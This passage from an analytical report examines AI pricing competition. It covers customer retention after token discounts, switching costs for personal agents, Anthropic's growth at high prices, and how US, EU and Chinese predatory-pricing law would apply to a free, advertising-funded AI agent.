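OpenRouter says about three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies. Apart from Anthropic, those companies generally saw their token use rise, though more slowly than OpenAI's. Some of the new use was therefore work that nobody would have paid for at the old price.

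### Who stays after a discount

More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the offer. In the six days after it ended, 32% of them used the models again, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. Total daily use of the two models was 38% higher than during the offer, so the customers who stayed were probably much larger than average.

The result is encouraging for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of loyalty. Although the price doubled when the offer ended, Luna still cost 80% less than in early July, and six days is too short to show a habit. People who lose a free plan face a bigger change because they have to start paying.

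A company that charges by the token can lose two-thirds of its new customers and still gain if the heaviest users stay. Under a flat subscription, those users could cost more to serve than they pay. Retention figures therefore mean little unless the pricing terms are also known.

Companies tend to try several models and then settle on one. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of customers of Microsoft's cloud service Azure using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% two years later. But most of those companies put over 90% of their use through a single model. These figures are a poor measure of competition between suppliers, because Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time. A company using two OpenAI models counts as using several, and one that also bought from Anthropic elsewhere may not. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that apps on OpenRouter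 commonly used several models.

These studies suggest that a giveaway can win a trial much more easily than it can win a company's main business. Consumers in India behaved similarly when ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity were all offering free subscriptions. One PhD student in Hyderabad was using the free ChatGPT and Gemini plans together. In November 2025, 46% of ChatGPT's monthly users in India opened the app daily, compared with 20% for Perplexity and 14% for Gemini, according to figures from the app tracker Sensor Tower reported by Khaleej Times. All three services were free, so price can't explain why people returned to ChatGPT most often. However, Google's offer through Jio was only weeks old, and many people may have opened Gemini once out of curiosity.

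### Whether agents are harder to leave than chatbots

A personal agent remembers its user's preferences, has access to their accounts and carries out standing instructions. Memory is probably the easiest of these to move. A user can ask the agent to list what it has stored and paste the list into a rival agent, although some details will be lost. Reconnecting an email account or calendar takes minutes, because the data stays with the provider.

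Standing instructions are harder to replace. An agent that has paid bills correctly for six months has earned some trust. A new one may misread the same instructions, so the user has to check its work for a while before relying on it. This is similar to the model-specific experience that Xu and colleagues describe, except that a customer gains it instead of a software company.

Connected accounts also make people less likely to use several agents at once. People can keep a second chatbot for free, but adding a second agent means giving another company access to their email and perhaps their bank account. This favours the agent a person sets up first, so a free offer at launch may be worth more to an agent's supplier than to a chatbot's.

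The same access can drive people away. Montana's attorney general is leading a multi-state investigation into Muse after reports that the agent had shown users other people's bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Offering an agent for free is unlikely to keep users who believe it has exposed their finances.

For a rough estimate of what this attachment is worth, suppose moving to a new agent takes three hours and the user values their time at $20 an hour. The old supplier can then overcharge them by up to $60 in total before leaving saves them money. In the autumn of 2026, Muse cost about $60 a year for each person who had set it up, at Meta's list prices and with a quarter of them running one 50-step task a day. An overcharge of $60 would therefore pay for one free year, or ten if Meta achieves the tenfold gain in efficiency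 that Zuckerberg expects.

The three-hour figure is a guess. Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX have not published how many of their users keep a rival's agent or how many leave, so the argument that agents retain users better than chatbots do still rests mostly on reasoning.

### Anthropic's growth at high prices

Anthropic is the best counterexample to the idea that the company with the cheapest compute wins. Its quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $17.0 billion between the first and third quarters of 2026, even though in July its Claude Opus 4.8 cost nearly six times as much per output token as Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

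Rolfes explains this by the cost of mistakes. In his analysis, a typical business task costs 60 cents per attempt with Opus and 13 cents with Muse Spark. He assumes that Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%, and that each failure costs $17, or about ten minutes of an employee's time. The cost of a completed task is then

(price per attempt + $17 × chance of failure) ÷ chance of success.

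This comes to $2.56 for Opus and $5.83 for Muse Spark. With a 15-point difference in reliability, Opus is the better buy whenever a failure costs more than $2.24.

The ranking depends on the success rates, which Rolfes did not measure. If Muse Spark succeeded 87.6% of the time, the two models would cost the same. The gap may have narrowed since July, because Muse Spark 1.3 roughly matched GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent in September.

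The same reasoning applies to a free agent. Suppose a person does one task a day and can use either a free agent that succeeds 75% of the time or a $20 monthly subscription that succeeds 90% of the time. The subscription costs about 67 cents per task and avoids 15 failures in every 100 tasks. It is worth buying if a failure costs the person more than about $4.44, or 13 minutes of their time at $20 an hour. A wrongly booked flight easily costs that much, but a poor restaurant suggestion may not.

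Consumers may find it hard to see differences in reliability between agents. A business can count how many invoices an agent gets wrong, but someone who books two trips a year has few results to compare. Rolfes expects that people will not pay for quality they cannot perceive. If so, giveaways are more likely to determine who wins the market for personal agents than the market for business software, where Anthropic earns most of its money.

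Anthropic did not charge everyone high prices, either. Its heaviest subscribers paid far less than list price, but subscriptions provided only about a fifth of its revenue. The rest came from customers on other terms, some with negotiated discounts.

Anthropic's customers also tend to replace one Claude model with another. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose, while use of rivals' models barely changed. But programmers on OpenRouter mostly preferred Claude only until August 2025, when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap coding model.

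Price competition reached Anthropic in 2026, though later than the headlines suggested. Rolfes wrote in July that a cut of 15% or more in Anthropic's or OpenAI's flagship prices by the end of August would indicate a true price war. Ars Technica reported a price war in August, but Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5 was a better model than Opus 4.8 at the same price. The flagship cuts came in November. Willison reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra each cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than their predecessors. Good models had let Anthropic charge more than Meta, but not more than an equally capable rival.

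### Competition law in three jurisdictions

Predatory pricing means selling below cost to drive out competitors. The United States, the European Union and China all prohibit it, but a complainant has to prove different things in each.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies the rule covers | Those with monopoly power or a strong chance of gaining it | Dominant companies | Internet platforms and the merchants on them |
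| What matters besides a price below cost | Likely recoupment | How far the price is below cost, and sometimes a plan to eliminate a competitor | An aim of driving out competitors or monopolising the market |
| Main obstacle to a case against a free agent funded by advertising | Users can leave if the price rises | The company may not dominate the market for agents | The rules exempt services that are free for the long term |

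The US Supreme Court set the test for predatory pricing in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a case about cheap cigarettes. The complainant must show that the company priced below an appropriate measure of cost and was likely to recoup its losses by later charging more than a competitive price. The test requires likely recoupment because customers gain from a low price if it never rises.

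The main difficulty in a case against Muse would be proving recoupment. A complainant would have to show that Meta could eventually drive out its rivals and then overcharge shoppers or merchants. Meta intends to keep most people's use free and charge merchants a commission. An ordinary commission is not recoupment in the legal sense, because Meta could earn it with all its rivals still in business.

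Some economists think an AI company could gain that kind of power. Training a model is expensive while answering a question is cheap, and a company with more users collects more data, which improves its models and attracts still more users. Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, and the turnover among models supports them. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of its tokens, and none of them had existed that February. People may switch agents less often because they have to move their accounts and instructions, but a $60 switching cost would not support a monopoly price for long.

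The American test gives a rival little protection if Meta never raises the price. Rolfes argues that Meta wants models cheap because it earns its money from advertising and its apps. If he is right, free tokens could put a startup such as Instinct out of business without Meta ever recouping anything, and the startup would probably lose in court.

European law doesn't require proof that a company could recoup its losses, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *France Télécom* (2009), a case about broadband sold below cost. Since its *AKZO* judgment of 1991, the court has presumed an abuse when a dominant company charges less than its average variable cost, which counts only the costs that rise with output. A price above that level but below average total cost is an abuse if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

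However, the rule applies only to dominant companies. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026) says that dominance is generally unlikely below a 40% market share, although the Commission may find it at lower shares, especially in digital markets. By October, Meta had launched Muse only in the United States and Canada, and it faces several rivals. A complainant in Europe might argue that Meta is dominant in social networking and is using that position to enter a neighbouring market. The Court of Justice accepted a similar argument about drinks cartons in *Tetra Pak* (1996), but only because the two markets were closely linked.

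The European Commission adopted new guidelines on abuse of dominance on 3 September 2026. The draft would have let it presume harm from five practices, including predatory pricing, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026). The Commission partly changed this approach after heavy criticism. The final *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) still refer to digital markets in which strong network effects and "winner-takes-all" dynamics are increasingly common, so officials are unlikely to ignore a free agent that quickly gained most of the market.

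European law may be more useful than US law to independent coding tools, which buy tokens from the same companies that undercut them. The European guidelines treat a margin squeeze as a separate type of abuse, whereas the US Supreme Court held in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) that a margin squeeze is not enough for a case on its own.

China's most relevant pricing rules took effect on 10 April 2026, after that year's Lunar New Year promotions. Allen & Gledhill's *China’s new internet platform pricing rules* (2026) explains that platforms may not sell below cost to drive out competitors or monopolise a market. A business that genuinely offers free services over the long term is exempt if this promotes innovation and improves the long-term welfare of businesses and consumers. The rules also cover companies that sell through their own websites, so they probably apply to AI apps.

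A permanently free agent funded by advertising could qualify for that exemption. Alibaba's New Year vouchers would have been harder to defend, because they lasted a few weeks and paid mostly for food and drink. In both China and the United States, a permanent free tier is therefore legally safer than a short giveaway followed by a price rise, even though it may harm rivals more.

Two related Chinese laws matter less for free compute. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids e-commerce platforms from forcing sellers to price below cost, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). That protects a tea shop from having to fund a platform's promotion, but it doesn't stop an AI company from giving away its own tokens. A draft revision of the Pricing Law would prohibit selling services, as well as goods, below cost to exclude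 competitors. In China Daily's *Pricing law overhaul to ensure fair competition* (2025), the legal scholar Han Wei defines the offence as using a low price for the purpose of exclusion or monopoly. That purpose is hard to prove when almost every company says it gives tokens away so people can try its product.

### Measuring the cost of a free agent

Meta could argue that even a price of zero is not below cost. Its variable cost may be close to zero on chips that would otherwise be idle. It could also argue that merchants pay for the service. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court required judges to consider both sides of a platform that links a buyer and a seller in one transaction. If a judge applied this to Muse, merchants' commissions would count towards the price.

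Training costs are harder to account for. Meta pays them before the first user arrives, and they don't rise with each new user, so average variable cost excludes them. Average total cost should include a share, but there is no agreed way to calculate it. Muse Spark also serves developers and Muse Code, and the training cost per task depends on how many tasks the model performs before Meta replaces it, which may be within months. Meta cannot know that number when it sets the price.

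The outcome of a case can depend on which costs are counted. Anthropic's estimated revenue in 2025 was 1.7 times what it spent on inference, but only about two-thirds of what it spent on inference and training together. It would have been pricing below cost if training was included, even though its prices were among the highest in the market. Under any rule that counted all current training spending, most fast-growing AI companies would be pricing below cost, because they spend this year on the models they will sell next year.

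Price cuts raise the same problem. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* attributes the list-price cuts of July 2026 to greater efficiency, and a company that passes on real savings is competing fairly under any of these laws. But OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, and left Sol's unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that customers had become much more interested in price and that cheap Chinese models were adding to the pressure. Competition probably influenced which customers received the savings, although OpenAI may also have saved more on its smallest model. To check this, a regulator would need cost figures that OpenAI doesn't publish.

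### Complaints so far, and the case for cheap access

By early December 2026, nobody seems to have brought a predatory-pricing case over a free AI agent. In a prominent antitrust suit that year, AI users in Florida and California made nearly the opposite complaint. They accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", or slow their development together (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). Meta, the most generous of the companies offering personal agents, is not among the four. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had refused to join, citing liability and competition.

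The Montana-led investigation is about how Muse handles personal data, not what it charges. China's market regulator came closest to acting on giveaways when it summoned seven companies during the New Year promotions, though it may have been as concerned about food delivery as about AI.

Critics of tougher rules argue that cheap access mainly benefits users. Truth on the Market's *Competing Too Well* (2026) objects that the European Commission needs to show only that exclusion is more than hypothetical, not that consumers would be materially worse off. Applied to a free agent, that standard could put a known benefit to users at risk to prevent a harm that might not occur. For someone who gives Muse one 50-step task a day, the benefit is about $20 of computing a month at list prices.

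The Commission answers that worse products, less innovation and less choice can also harm consumers. Low prices may reduce choice indirectly. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* discusses an argument by Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton, that AI developers will move into applications if selling models becomes a low-margin business. They would then compete with the companies that buy their models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do with Cursor.

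The critics have the stronger case for now. Grok Bot doubled its paying users in the month after Muse launched, and Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in a quarter when Meta was selling a capable model for much less. Instinct, the rival with the least income of its own, raised $1 billion the month Muse launched. A regulator who stopped Meta from giving Muse away would be protecting companies that were still growing, and users would immediately lose free access. That judgement would change if investors stopped funding Meta's rivals, because users would then have fewer alternatives when the free allowance shrank.
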